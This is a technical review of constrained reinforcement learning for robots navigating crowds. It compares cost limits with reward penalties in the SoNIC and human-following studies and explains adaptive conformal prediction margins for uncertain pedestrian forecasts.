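SoNIC takes only one penalty out of the reward, the one for crowding people. The robot still gets +10 for reaching its goal, −20 for a collision and +2 for each metre of progress. Yao and colleagues say they don't aim to replace reward shaping entirely, because the robot needs these terms to learn the basic task.

The progress reward raises the λ needed to make the robot wait. Waiting for one second 5 m from the goal lowers the return by about 0.7, including 0.4 for delayed progress. If the robot drives on and spends that second 0.1 m inside somebody's zone, it incurs a constraint cost of 1.0. Waiting is therefore better when λ is above 0.7, or above 0.3 without the progress reward. At the rate in the worked update, λ would take about 470 updates to climb from 0.1 to 0.7 and about 160 to reach 0.3, so the progress reward triples the time before the robot learns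 to wait.

With a fixed closeness penalty, adding a progress term to the reward would have made the robot intrude more. With a limit on intrusion, λ rises to compensate, so the designer can change the reward without choosing a new limit. The average intrusion should stay the same if training runs long enough for λ to adjust.

The collision penalty and the constraint both discourage the robot from getting too close to people, and they count some harm twice. When the robot touches somebody, it is 0.25 m inside the zone around that person's current position. If the simulator records a cost for that step, the cost is at least 0.625, more than the average allowance for a whole episode. The robot also loses 20 in reward. At λ = 0.7, a cost of 0.625 is equivalent to losing only 0.44 in reward, so the double counting hardly changes the total penalty for a collision. But a robot that keeps its distance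 to avoid losing 20 also intrudes less, so λ settles lower than it would if only the cost discouraged intrusion. The final λ therefore understates how much the policy gives up to avoid people.

Dropping the collision penalty would cause a worse problem. Only the cost would then penalize a collision, and it would count about the same as one second spent 6 cm inside somebody's zone. The robot could then do better by crashing early, as it could with a heavy closeness penalty.

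### Separate costs for separate behaviours

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, take much more out of the reward. Their robot follows one person through an indoor space with obstacles and 39 other people. Staying close to the target often conflicts with keeping away from everyone else. The reward covers only success, collisions and losing the target (a distance of more than 5 m), while three costs cover everything else.

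| Cost | What it measures | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Distance to the target beyond 1 m | Average equal to a set value |
| People | Deepest intrusion into other people's zones | Average at or below a limit |
| Obstacles | How far the gap to the nearest obstacle falls short of 0.5 m | Average at or below a limit |

Each cost has its own critic and its own multiplier, and the combined advantage becomes

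$$\hat A=\frac{\hat A_R-\lambda_F\hat A_F-\lambda_H\hat A_H-\lambda_O\hat A_O}{1+\lambda_F+\lambda_H+\lambda_O},$$

with subscripts $F$, $H$ and $O$ for following, humans and obstacles. The reward can be sparse because the following cost gives the robot a signal at every step, as the progress reward does in SoNIC. In SoNIC, Yao and colleagues fixed the strength of that pull at 2 per metre. In the human-following design, training adjusts the pull towards the target as well as the push away from other people.

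Gong and colleagues use an equality constraint for following because a robot can be too close to its target as well as too far away. They let $\lambda_F$ go below zero, which rewards the robot for dropping back, while the other two multipliers stop at zero. If $\lambda_F$ fell to −1 while the others were at zero, the denominator would be zero and the update would break down, a problem they don't discuss. The equality also holds only on average, so a robot can satisfy it by alternately crowding its target and lagging behind.

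Constrained learning is attractive mainly because each limit refers to one behaviour. In Gong and colleagues' tests, tightening a limit generally improved the corresponding behaviour, but doubling the reward weight for that behaviour did not reliably do so. The limits are harder to interpret than they sound, because the published settings don't include the coefficients that convert metres into cost. Without them, a limit of 3.6 can't be converted into a distance.

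Separate limits can also conflict. If the target walks through a dense group, there may be no policy that stays close enough to the target while intruding as little as required. Both multipliers then keep rising, which reduces the relative weight of the outcome reward, including its collision penalty. At $\lambda_F=\lambda_H=10$ and $\lambda_O=0$, that weight is less than 5 per cent in the combined advantage.

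### What an average limit allows

The constraint applies to the expected cost, so it guarantees little about any single trip. Suppose that on one trip in ten a SoNIC robot spends two seconds 0.2 m inside somebody's zone, leaving a gap of only 5 cm, and that it never intrudes on the other nine. The intrusion on the bad trip adds up to 1.6 m, so the average is 0.16 m, exactly the allowance. A limit on the average doesn't rule out any particular trip, however bad, but it does limit how common bad trips can be. With a mean cost of 0.4, at most 10 per cent of episodes can have a cost of 4 or more.

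The average also runs over all the crowds in training. If half of the episodes have sparse crowds and half have dense ones, a policy can meet the limit by intruding on nobody in the sparse crowds and intruding twice as much as the limit in the dense ones. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of crowd, but no limit applies to crowds that were missing from training.

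Even in the training crowds, the finished robot will probably intrude a little less than it did on average during training, because it drives without the random variation used then, though only a separate test can confirm this.

Ray and colleagues list stricter kinds of limit that fit the same framework. One caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, and another applies a separate limit in every state. He and colleagues limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of episodes. For a total cost $C$ and a level α, it is

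$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\Big\{u+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-u,0)]}{1-\alpha}\Big\}.$$

The best $u$ is the threshold at which the worst episodes begin. With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average over the worst tenth of episodes. For the robot above, CVaR is 4, ten times the average over all episodes, so a CVaR limit of 0.4 would rule out its policy.

To apply such a limit, He and colleagues train a cost critic that predicts a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. They also give the policy a running cost budget as an extra input. Their update for λ is approximate because it compares the limit with the average cost plus the threshold $u$, instead of with CVaR. For a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode, that sum is 2, but CVaR is 1.

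In their obstacle tests without pedestrians, a method that limits average cost had a lower average cost than theirs (1.17 against 1.52) but collided in more episodes (4.0 per cent against 1.7). This is weak evidence because the collision rates varied by almost 5 percentage points, but it fits the argument that a low average can coexist with more serious failures. A CVaR limit also has drawbacks, since the tail average is harder to estimate when only a tenth of the episodes bear directly on it, and it still describes only the training crowds.

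None of these limits checks an action before the robot carries it out. Yao and colleagues (2025) write that their method controls total cost over time, while a control barrier function restricts how fast safety may decrease at each moment.

### When λ oscillates or keeps rising

The multiplier λ reacts late because it adds up past excesses. It grows as long as intrusion is above the limit, so it peaks just as intrusion falls back to the limit. The penalty is then too strong and the robot becomes overcautious, which makes λ fall until the robot intrudes too much again.

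A simple model shows the cycle. Let $x$ be the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $y$ the amount by which λ exceeds the value that would hold the cost steady. Suppose that the policy lowers its cost at a rate $ay$. The update for λ raises $y$ at a rate $\eta x$. Together these give

$$\dot x=-ay,\quad \dot y=\eta x\quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot x=-a\eta x,$$

which is the equation of a frictionless pendulum. The cost swings around the limit with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{a\eta}$ and never settles. In real training, the shape of the reward and cost functions often adds some friction, and the swings can die out.

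Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analysed this behaviour and added friction deliberately. They borrowed the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines three terms. The usual sum of past excesses is the integral term. The proportional term depends on the current excess, and the derivative term on how fast the cost is rising. In the simple model, a proportional term $K_Px$ in the penalty changes the equation to

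$$\ddot x+aK_P\dot x+a\eta x=0,$$

and the new middle term damps the swings. The derivative term strengthens the penalty while the cost is still on its way up. Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks from Ray and colleagues' benchmark, where it greatly reduced the oscillations and the violations that came with them.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that a tight limit and an unsafe starting policy make the integral term grow quickly. The paper replaces the sum with a running average, so that early violations fade. Once training has settled, however, a running average is positive only if the cost is still above the limit. By the published formulas, a policy that needs a positive λ will therefore end up slightly over its limit. Work on faster updates continues, and the textbook *Deep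 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions another type of controller from this year.

SoNIC uses the plain update with a low learning rate, and the average costs in its training runs came close to each limit that Yao and colleagues tried. Slow updates also fit the theory, since according to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. With slow updates, many of the policies during training may break the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous for a robot learning among people. If the cost is still oscillating when training stops, the last policy's cost may be near a peak, so designers should measure the cost of the policy they intend to use.

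Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. When the simulated people can't see the robot, they may walk into its protected zones even if it stands still, so in a dense enough crowd every policy has an average cost above 0.4. The multiplier then rises with every update, and the weight on reward, $1/(1+\lambda)$, shrinks towards zero. With enough training, the policy learns only to avoid intrusion, for example by retreating to an empty corner until the episode ends. The robot freezes again, this time because of the limit rather than a large collision penalty. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges, which the designer has to find by trying several.

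He and colleagues put an upper bound on λ. This keeps the penalty from swamping the reward, but once λ reaches the bound, it acts as an ordinary fixed penalty and no longer enforces the limit on intrusion. If intrusion stays above the limit while λ keeps rising, the limit may be out of reach, although early in training λ may just not have risen far enough yet.

### Other ways to enforce the limit

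Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and co-workers published in 2017, calculates the penalty weight afresh at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the last one, so past violations don't accumulate in it. Each update estimates how reward and cost change among policies close to the current one, then selects the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets the limit. In theory, every policy during training nearly satisfies the limit. However, the estimates are approximate, and each update requires a slow search for a step size that works. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, which helps explain why PPO-Lagrangian became the usual choice.

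Projection-based CPO first updates the policy to improve the reward, ignoring the limit, then moves to the nearest policy that meets it. Methods based on Lyapunov functions, a tool for proving that a system stays within bounds, combine a similar projection with a layer that corrects individual actions. Stooke and colleagues report that the Lyapunov methods had mixed gains over Lagrangian methods and took considerably more work to implement.

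Interior-point methods keep the policy's cost below the limit by adding a term to the objective that falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. The weight on this term has to be tuned, and the resulting policy earns somewhat less reward than the best policy that meets the limit. These methods also usually need a starting policy that already meets the limit, which a new robot moving at random through a crowd doesn't have.

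## Penalty against constraint: the direct comparisons

In theory, a fixed penalty with the right weight has the same best policy as a constraint. Only experiments can therefore show whether constrained training makes the robot navigate better or just saves the designer from searching for that weight. Two experiments compare the methods directly, one on reaching a goal through a crowd and one on following a person.

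### One intrusion signal used in two ways

In the first comparison, part of the SoNIC experiments, Yao and colleagues tested four versions with the same attention network, forecasts of people's movements and estimates of how far off those forecasts may be. The first version has no intrusion term. The second subtracts SoNIC's intrusion cost from the reward at every step. The third, SoNIC, keeps that cost out of the reward and limits its average total to 0.4 per episode. The fourth ignores intrusion and limits the collision rate to 3 per cent. They trained each version three times and tested each policy on 1,250 episodes among people who ignored the robot.

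| Version | Success | Collisions | Intrusion time | Navigation time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion term | 94.08% | 5.92% | 8.81% | 13.35 s | 19.88 m |
| Intrusion as a penalty | 94.91% | 5.09% | 6.68% | 13.47 s | 20.02 m |
| Intrusion under a limit (SoNIC) | 96.93% | 2.93% | 2.72% | 17.54 s | 24.27 m |
| Collisions under a limit | 93.79% | 5.71% | 4.74% | 19.94 s | 26.32 m |

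With the constraint, the robot hit somebody in 110 of 3,750 test episodes, compared with 191 with the penalty, and spent less than half as much of its time intruding. Each version's collision rate varied by about 0.6 percentage points between training runs, roughly what chance alone would produce in tests of this size. The 2.2-point gap between the versions is therefore unlikely to be luck, even with only three runs of each.

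The penalty itself had little effect. Compared with having no intrusion term, it reduced intrusion time by a quarter and added only 0.12 s to the average trip, and the small drop in collisions is within the variation between runs. The penalty was probably light, since it barely slowed the robot.

Setting the penalty equal to the cost fixes λ at 1, whereas SoNIC's multiplier can keep rising until average intrusion falls to the limit, so the comparison may not be fair. By the earlier estimate, a robot 5 m from its goal with λ at 1 would wait one second, but not two, to avoid being 0.1 m inside somebody's zone for one second. Yao and colleagues don't report the multiplier's final value, and they tried only one penalty weight.

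The constraint also accounts for less of SoNIC's headline gain than the abstract might suggest. Yao and colleagues put the improvement in success rate over CrowdNav++ at 11.67 per cent, which is a ratio. In percentage points, the rise from 86.80 to 96.93 per cent is 10.1. The ablation divides it as follows:

| Change | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| New training settings and a simpler reward | 5.9 points |
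| Uncertainty estimates as an input | 1.4 points |
| Intrusion penalty | 0.8 points |
| Constraint in place of the penalty | 2.0 points |

More than half of the gain came before the robot had any information about uncertainty or any term for intrusion. A developer who compared only SoNIC and CrowdNav++ could easily attribute the whole gain to the constraint.

Yao and colleagues presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2025. The conference paper and the SoNIC preprint report the same experiment, with identical figures for the versions they share, so the later paper isn't a replication. The conference paper adds new baselines but leaves out the penalised version and the version with a collision limit, so the direct comparison between penalty and constraint appears only in the preprint.

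### What safety costs in travel time

The constrained robot took 4.1 s (30 per cent) longer per trip than the penalised one. Its paths were 21 per cent longer, so much of the extra time went into detours. A small part of the difference may come from slow, difficult trips that only the constrained robot completes, since navigation time covers only successful trips. Even if those trips, about 2 per cent of the total, all took the full 50 s, they would add only 0.7 s to the average.

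Yao and colleagues accept longer trips in exchange for safety and note that a designer can adjust this tradeoff by changing the cost limit. To show this, they trained one policy at each of five limits and tested each policy on 1,250 episodes.

| Cost limit | Average intrusion allowed per episode | Collisions | Intrusion time | Navigation time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 m | 2.80% | 2.73% | 18.52 s | 25.24 m |
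| 0.6 | 0.24 m | 3.04% | 3.59% | 16.16 s | 22.96 m |
| 0.8 | 0.32 m | 5.44% | 5.61% | 13.60 s | 20.33 m |
| 1.0 | 0.40 m | 5.68% | 6.62% | 13.53 s | 20.19 m |
| 1.2 | 0.48 m | 6.24% | 7.31% | 12.97 s | 19.45 m |

The limit lets the designer control intrusion fairly predictably. Tripling it raised intrusion time by a factor of 2.7, with an increase at every step in between. Collisions and travel time also changed in the expected direction at each step, but much less evenly.

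Compared with the loosest limit, the strictest prevented about 34 collisions per thousand trips and made each trip 5.6 s longer, which is about 160 s of extra travel for each collision avoided. Most of the benefit came from tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.6, which prevented 24 collisions per thousand trips and added about 107 s of travel for each one. Tightening it further to 0.4 added another 2.4 s per trip, but collisions in the test fell only from 38 to 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

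Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training converges. On these figures, a designer who cares about travel time might prefer a limit of 0.6. Trips take 13 per cent less time than at 0.4 and the collision rate is about the same, but the robot intrudes for slightly more of its journey. A hospital might still choose 0.4 to reduce intrusion.

However, all five policies come from a single training seed. In the main experiment, the navigation time of the policies with a limit of 0.4 had a standard deviation of 0.86 s across seeds, which is more than the difference between the policies with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The jump in collisions between limits of 0.6 and 0.8 is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes, but in a second set of training runs it might occur at a different limit or be more gradual.

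### The comparison at equal travel time

The penalised robot took 13.47 s per trip. The robot constrained with a limit of 1.0 travels equally fast, so the two can be compared at the same speed.

| Measure | Penalty | Constraint, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 94.91% | 94.32% |
| Collisions | 5.09% | 5.68% |
| Intrusion time | 6.68% | 6.62% |
| Navigation time | 13.47 s | 13.53 s |
| Path length | 20.02 m | 20.19 m |
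| Social distance | 0.42 m | 0.42 m |

The two are almost the same on every measure. The constraint's advantage in the main experiment may therefore come largely from SoNIC's slower, safer operating point, which a heavier penalty might also have reached.

We would expect this near match from the theory. The penalised policy has a fixed weight of 1 on cost, so the multiplier λ of the policy with a limit of 1.0 probably settled near 1. Meeting the stricter limit of 0.4 would have required a higher λ. On this reading, the main experiment compares a light penalty with a heavy one whose weight the training program found automatically.

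The policy with a limit of 0.8 is slightly better evidence for the constraint. It took 13.60 s, only 0.13 s longer than the penalised robot, and its intrusion time was a percentage point lower, at 5.61 per cent. Its collision rate of 5.44 per cent was no better. The penalised policies' intrusion time varied by about half a percentage point between training runs, so the reduction in intrusion time could be real, but a single policy isn't enough to establish it.

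These tests also don't rule out a modest safety advantage for the constrained policy at equal speed. It had 71 collisions in 1,250 episodes, and the penalised policies had 191 in 3,750. Given chance variation in the test episodes alone, its true collision rate could be anywhere from about 1 percentage point lower than theirs to 2 points higher. Differences between training runs widen that range.

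Yao and colleagues could settle the matter by training penalised policies with weights of, say, 2, 4 and 8, several times each, and plotting collisions against travel time next to the results for the five limits. If the heavier penalties also cut collisions to 3 per cent at about 16 s per trip, the benefit of the constraint would be that it finds a suitable weight. If the penalised robots froze or needed longer trips for the same safety, constrained training would also have improved the driving itself.

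The second result is plausible because a heavy fixed penalty can teach an untrained robot to stand still, while SoNIC's multiplier starts low and rises gradually. In Yao and colleagues' learning curves, SoNIC's reward also rises faster and ends higher than that of the version without an intrusion term.

Those curves don't settle the question, because they leave out the penalised version. They may also favour slow policies. If the plotted reward is the undiscounted sum over an episode, as is common, taking longer doesn't lower it, while each collision avoided adds at least 30. That is the difference between −20 for hitting someone and +10 for arriving. A slow policy with fewer collisions can then score higher on the plot even if its discounted return, which training maximises, is lower.

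### Why slower driving isn't enough

The version with a limit on collisions was the slowest of the four. It took 6.6 s longer per trip than the version without an intrusion term but collided about as often, in 5.71 per cent of episodes compared with 5.92. Its collision rate was nearly twice its limit of 3 per cent. It also ran out of time in 0.51 per cent of episodes, while the penalised version never did.

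So a robot can be much slower without being measurably safer. SoNIC didn't become safer merely by taking longer, which limits the argument about operating points. Its intrusion cost also gave more frequent feedback than a collision limit does. Yao and colleagues suggest that limiting collisions may make a policy too conservative to take available openings.

Less intrusion doesn't always mean fewer collisions. The collision-limited robot spent 4.74 per cent of its time intruding, about half as much as the robot without an intrusion term, but hit people almost as often. A robot can keep well away from people for most of a trip and still misjudge the few moments when a collision is possible. A designer who limits intrusion therefore has to measure collisions separately.

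The collision rates of the penalised and collision-limited robots differ by less than a percentage point, but the penalised robot arrives 6.5 s earlier. A simple penalty on a frequent, graded signal did better than a constraint on a rare one. In these experiments, the choice of what to measure mattered at least as much as the choice between penalty and constraint.

This run is only one attempt at limiting collisions. Yao and colleagues don't give the cost they assigned to each collision, which affects how quickly λ responds. A larger cost, faster updates to λ or longer training might have brought the rate closer to 3 per cent. The run also tests the general idea within SoNIC's network, not the earlier system by Zhiqian Zhou and co-workers (2023) that they cite as an example of it.

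### Limits and weights in human following

Gong and colleagues made the second comparison in August 2026, with the robot that follows one person among 39 others. The constrained version has the three separate limits described earlier. The weighted version has the same network and the same margins around people, but subtracts the three costs from its reward. Gong and colleagues tested three settings of each version, with 1,250 episodes per setting.

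In the table, the tight limit is 3.2, the middle one is 3.6 and the loose one is 4.0. The obstacle limit and weight stay the same throughout.

| Setting | Collisions with people | Target lost | Average distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: tight on people, loose on following | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
| Limits: middle on both | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Limits: loose on people, tight on following | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
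| Weights: people doubled | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Weights: both at 1 | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
| Weights: following doubled | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

Both behaviours changed in the intended direction when the limits changed. As Gong and colleagues loosened the limit on intrusion and tightened the one on following, collisions with people rose from 8.80 to 14.24 per cent of episodes, and episodes in which the robot lost its target fell from 10.08 to 3.20 per cent. These changes, of 68 and 86 episodes, are far larger than chance in the test would produce.

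The weights had much less effect. Doubling the weight on human safety reduced collisions with people from 161 episodes to 160. Doubling the weight on following left the average distance unchanged, while collisions rose by 32 episodes and lost targets by eight. The rise in lost targets could easily be chance, though the rise in collisions is less likely to be. It is safer to conclude that doubling the following weight didn't help the robot follow.

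Gong and colleagues conclude that limits give a designer direct, checkable control over behaviour, which adjusting reward weights "fundamentally cannot offer". Two doublings of the weights are too little evidence for a claim that broad. They show that these two changes failed from this starting point, which is useful because a designer might well try them first.

A reward weight can have no visible effect over one range and a large effect over another. In the earlier example of a one-second detour, the robot's choice switched at a penalty of 0.059 per squeeze, so doubling the penalty from 0.02 to 0.04 would change nothing, but doubling it again to 0.08 would change every trip. Real trips vary, so the response should be smoother, but the human-safety weight could still have been in a range where it had little effect. Gong and colleagues would have needed to try much larger weights to find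 out.

This uneven response is also a fair reason to use limits, because the designer doesn't know beforehand where the useful range lies. The advantage is convenience, though, since well-chosen weights could in theory give the same control.

Two other groups, Soualhi and colleagues and Kou and colleagues, got the wider clearance they wanted by changing a weight. Neither group could specify the resulting clearance in advance, as one can specify a cost limit, but both could adjust it through the weight.

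Gong and colleagues also varied the weights and the limits differently. They changed only one weight at a time but always moved both limits together, in opposite directions. A robot with a looser limit on intrusion can follow more closely even if its following limit stays the same, so this may partly explain the drop in lost targets. To separate the effects, they would have to change one limit at a time, and to test the weights in the same way as the limits, they would have to raise one weight while lowering the other.

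Changing these two limits also affected collisions with obstacles. These rose from 5.44 per cent in the middle setting to 8.16 per cent with the tight following limit, although the obstacle limit hadn't changed. With the tight intrusion limit, obstacle collisions were at least 7.36 per cent, since the middle setting had the lowest overall collision rate, 16.16 per cent. The obstacle limit applies to the robot's average closeness to obstacles, so the robot may have met the limit and still hit obstacles more often. A designer who adjusts one limit has to check the other behaviours again, much as they would after adjusting a weight.

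The overall results support constrained training more strongly than the two doublings do. With middle limits, the constrained robot completed 78.08 per cent of episodes, while the best weighted robot completed 71.60 per cent. The constrained robot also hit fewer people and fewer obstacles (5.44 per cent against 7.92 per cent for obstacles) and lost its target less often. Its average following distance was only 7 cm greater.

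In the SoNIC comparison, the constrained robot had fewer collisions but took longer, so a different balance between safety and speed could explain the gain. Here the constrained robot did better on both competing aims, which a simple shift in balance can't explain. Training with separate critics for separate costs may have helped it find a better policy, or all three weighted settings may have been poor choices. Gong and colleagues report the best of three settings for each version, so the number of attempts was equal, but three weights close together are weak evidence of how well a weighted reward could do.

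They also don't say how many times they trained each policy. The 1,250 episodes measure how well a finished policy performs, not how much the results would change if they trained it again. In the SoNIC experiments, the success rate of the version without an intrusion term had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across training runs. If results on the harder following task vary by several points between runs, that variation could account for part of the 6.5-point lead and hide a small benefit from doubling a weight.

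### One research group behind both comparisons

Jianpeng Yao is the first author of the SoNIC papers and shares first authorship of the human-following paper, and Jiachen Li is the senior author of all of them. The two studies also share a simulator, a training algorithm and a way of measuring intrusion. The human-following study extends the first to a new task, but it can't reveal a problem caused by something the studies share, such as how the group usually tunes its penalised baselines.

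Other groups have tested only parts of this comparison. Santjoko and colleagues reported a collision rate of 2.80 per cent for their constrained policy, which supports Yao and colleagues' figure, but they did not test a version with the same intrusion signal applied as a penalty. The comparison of average and tail costs by He and colleagues, described above, is between two kinds of limit rather than between a limit and a penalty.

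Reviewing earlier work, Yao and colleagues write that constrained algorithms had no significant advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in simple settings with few or static obstacles. They contrast this with their own tests in dense, moving crowds, where SoNIC outperformed earlier methods by a large margin. A penalty may be enough in a quiet corridor, where a robot rarely has to choose between intruding and waiting. In a dense crowd it faces that choice constantly, so the weight on intrusion matters more, as does having a method that finds a good weight.

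## How wide a margin to keep when predictions are uncertain

A limit on intrusion depends on the size of each person's protected zone, and no fixed size suits everyone. Suppose a robot forecasts where someone walking at 1 m/s will be in half a second by assuming they keep going straight. The forecast is off by a few centimetres if they do, but by 0.7 m if they turn 90 degrees just after it is made. A fixed margin of 0.25 m around the forecast position is far wider than needed in the first case, but only about a third of what is needed in the second.

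A margin of 0.7 m around everybody would leave the robot little room. The robot's radius is 0.2 m and an average person's is 0.4 m, so the robot's centre would have to stay out of a circle of 1.3 m radius around each person. Twenty such circles would cover 106 of the 144 square metres in the dense CrowdNav test if they didn't overlap. The robot therefore needs wide margins around a few people and narrow ones around the rest. Pohland and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise to estimate how erratic each person is. Yao and colleagues instead measure how wrong the robot's forecasts for each person have been so far.

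### Adaptive conformal inference

Their method comes from *conformal prediction*, which puts an error margin around the output of any forecasting model. In the basic version, the designer collects the model's errors on past cases and picks the margin that would have covered 90 per cent of them. That margin has about a 90 per cent chance of covering a new case if the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, a condition that fails when, for example, commuters start running for a train.

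Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the condition by correcting the margin after every forecast. Yao and colleagues keep a separate margin for each person and for each of the next five time steps. For the forecast two steps ahead, the procedure is:

1. Forecast where the person will be in two steps.
2. Two steps later, measure the distance between that forecast and the person's actual position.
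3. If the distance is larger than the margin, count a miss and widen the margin. Otherwise count a hit and narrow the margin slightly.

Let $m$ be the margin in metres, $s$ the step size, α the target share of misses, and $e$ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The update is

$$m\leftarrow m+s\,(e-\alpha).$$

With α = 0.1 and $s$ = 0.1, a miss adds 0.09 m and a hit removes 0.01 m. Nine hits undo one miss, so the margin stays level on average when one forecast in ten misses. If misses are more common, the margin grows until they become rarer.

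For example, suppose a robot keeps a margin of 0.2 m around a person who starts to weave, and every forecast is then off by 0.5 m. With steps of 0.25 s, four misses raise the margin to 0.56 m in one second. If the person then walks steadily again, the margin takes 36 hits, or nine seconds, to return to 0.2 m. The misses are exactly one in ten of the 40 forecasts, but they all occur in the one second when the person is hardest to predict.

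A larger step size makes the margin react faster but also fluctuate more. With $s$ = 0.2, two misses widen the margin enough to cover the weaving, and 18 hits undo that increase. In a test on a real robot, a person circled the robot and then stood still behind it, and the margins shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. The robot's laser scanner ran at about 6 scans per second, which gives about 18 updates in that time, enough to remove 0.36 m at this step size.

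### Combining several step sizes

The best step size depends on how quickly people's behaviour changes, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several estimators side by side, each with its own step size. Yao and colleagues use three, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

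After each measured error, every estimator receives a *pinball loss*. For a 10 per cent miss rate, the loss is 0.9 for each metre the margin was too narrow and 0.1 for each metre it was too wide. If the error was 0.5 m, a margin of 0.4 m has a loss of 0.09 and a margin of 0.6 m has a loss of 0.01. An estimator's weight shrinks as its losses add up, and the program picks one of the three margins at random, with probabilities set by the weights. Every estimator also gets a small fixed share of the weight at each step, so a fast estimator that did badly in a calm crowd can take over quickly when people begin to rush.

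Yao and colleagues print the pinball loss with its two weights swapped, which would favour narrow margins. Each of the three estimators still adjusts its own margin correctly, and the margins covered between 90.2 and 92.3 per cent of errors, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The formula may be a misprint, or the choice among the estimators may matter little.

### How the margin reaches the policy

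SoNIC's policy receives five forecast positions for each person, each with a margin. The cost uses only the first two positions, and the zone around each extends by its margin beyond the distance at which the robot and the person would touch. Leaving out the later forecasts probably keeps enough of the floor free, because the margin for the fifth step starts at 0.5 m, and zones with that margin around 20 people could alone cover 76 square metres.

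Once the robot is in use, a wider margin changes its path only if the network has learned to respond to the margin as an input. Nothing prevents the robot from driving into the margin, even if its width is exactly right.

### What 90 per cent coverage promises

Adding up the updates of one estimator over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{share of misses}=\alpha+\frac{m_T-m_0}{sT},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_T$ are the first and last margins. People can only walk so fast, so forecast errors and margins stay bounded and the last term fades as $T$ grows. In the long run the share of misses therefore approaches α, however people behave. Gibbs and Candès prove the equivalent result for their own version without any assumption about the data.

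A robot in a crowd may see a person for only five seconds, or 20 steps. If the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.6 m in that time, the formula gives a miss rate of 30 per cent.

Even when coverage reaches its target, it is a poor measure of safety at a given moment. With 20 people in view and a 10 per cent miss rate for each, an average of two people are outside their margins at each step. If the misses were independent, all 20 people would be inside their margins only 12 per cent of the time. A one-centimetre miss also lowers coverage as much as a one-metre miss.

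The average can also hide margins that alternate between too wide and too narrow, a criticism Osbert Bastani and co-workers made of the original method. Gibbs and Candès reply in their 2022 paper with evidence that the version with several estimators doesn't behave this way, but their data are stock-market volatility and COVID-19 case counts.

Those data also differ from a crowd in that a forecast of COVID-19 cases doesn't change how many people fall ill, whereas a robot's next move affects the people around it. Gibbs and Candès adapted their weighting scheme from an algorithm for control problems, in which actions affect what happens next, but dropped the part that deals with those effects. If a robot cuts into a gap for the first time, the person behind the gap may stop or jump aside, and the margin doesn't allow for this because it is based on errors from before that move.

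*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this problem by alternating between planning the robot's path and estimating how uncertain people's movements would be given that path. In simulation, the method balanced efficiency and social awareness well, although its planner sometimes found no feasible path.

### Tests in unfamiliar crowds

Yao and colleagues trained their policies among ORCA pedestrians and tested them without retraining in three other crowds. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, while nobody in training exceeded 1.5 m/s. In the second, people followed the social force model. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives the success rate, then the collision rate. The version with a penalty comes from the SoNIC preprint, which doesn't include the group test.

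| Version | Training crowd | Rushing people | Social force | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins, no constraint | 92.7%, 7.3% | 74.2%, 25.8% | 95.7%, 4.3% | 71.1%, 28.9% |
| Margins as input | 94.1%, 5.9% | 77.0%, 23.0% | 97.4%, 2.6% | 83.1%, 16.9% |
| Margins as input, intrusion penalty | 94.9%, 5.1% | 80.5%, 19.5% | 98.4%, 1.6% | – |
| Margins as input, constraint | 96.9%, 2.9% | 87.2%, 12.8% | 99.0%, 1.0% | 94.1%, 5.7% |

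Among rushing people, adding the margins to the input raised the success rate by 2.8 points, less than the 4.3-point spread between training runs. Adding the constraint raised it another 10.2 points. Results from the penalised version suggest that about 3.6 of those points came from discouraging intrusion at all and 6.6 from using a constraint instead of that particular penalty.

In the group test, using the margins as input added 12.1 points to the success rate, and the constraint added 11.0. Both figures are rough, because success rates varied by 4 to 8 points between training runs. CrowdNav++, which has no margins, succeeded in 81.8 per cent of the group episodes on average, with a spread of 15 points across three runs. A lucky training run without margins could therefore match the version that only has them as input. Yao and colleagues write that the version with margins as input fell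 below 76 per cent in this test, but in their table that result is listed for the version without them.

The social-force crowd is a weak test of robustness because it was easier than the training crowd. Every learned policy did better in it, and even the ORCA robot's success rate rose from 68 to 93 per cent.

When people rushed, the constrained policy's success rate fell by 9.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the version without margins. But the constrained policy's collision rate rose more than fourfold, to about one trip in eight, a slightly larger relative increase than the 3.5-fold rise without margins.

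The constrained policy was also slower, taking 18.3 s per trip among rushing people and 20.2 s among groups, compared with 14.1 s and 15.7 s for the version that only had margins as input. In the training crowd, a looser limit made the robot faster but removed most of the constraint's safety advantage. Yao and colleagues didn't test looser limits in unfamiliar crowds. As in the training crowd, slowness alone can't explain the result, since the version with a limit on collisions took 20.0 s among rushing people and still hit somebody in 17.3 per cent of episodes.

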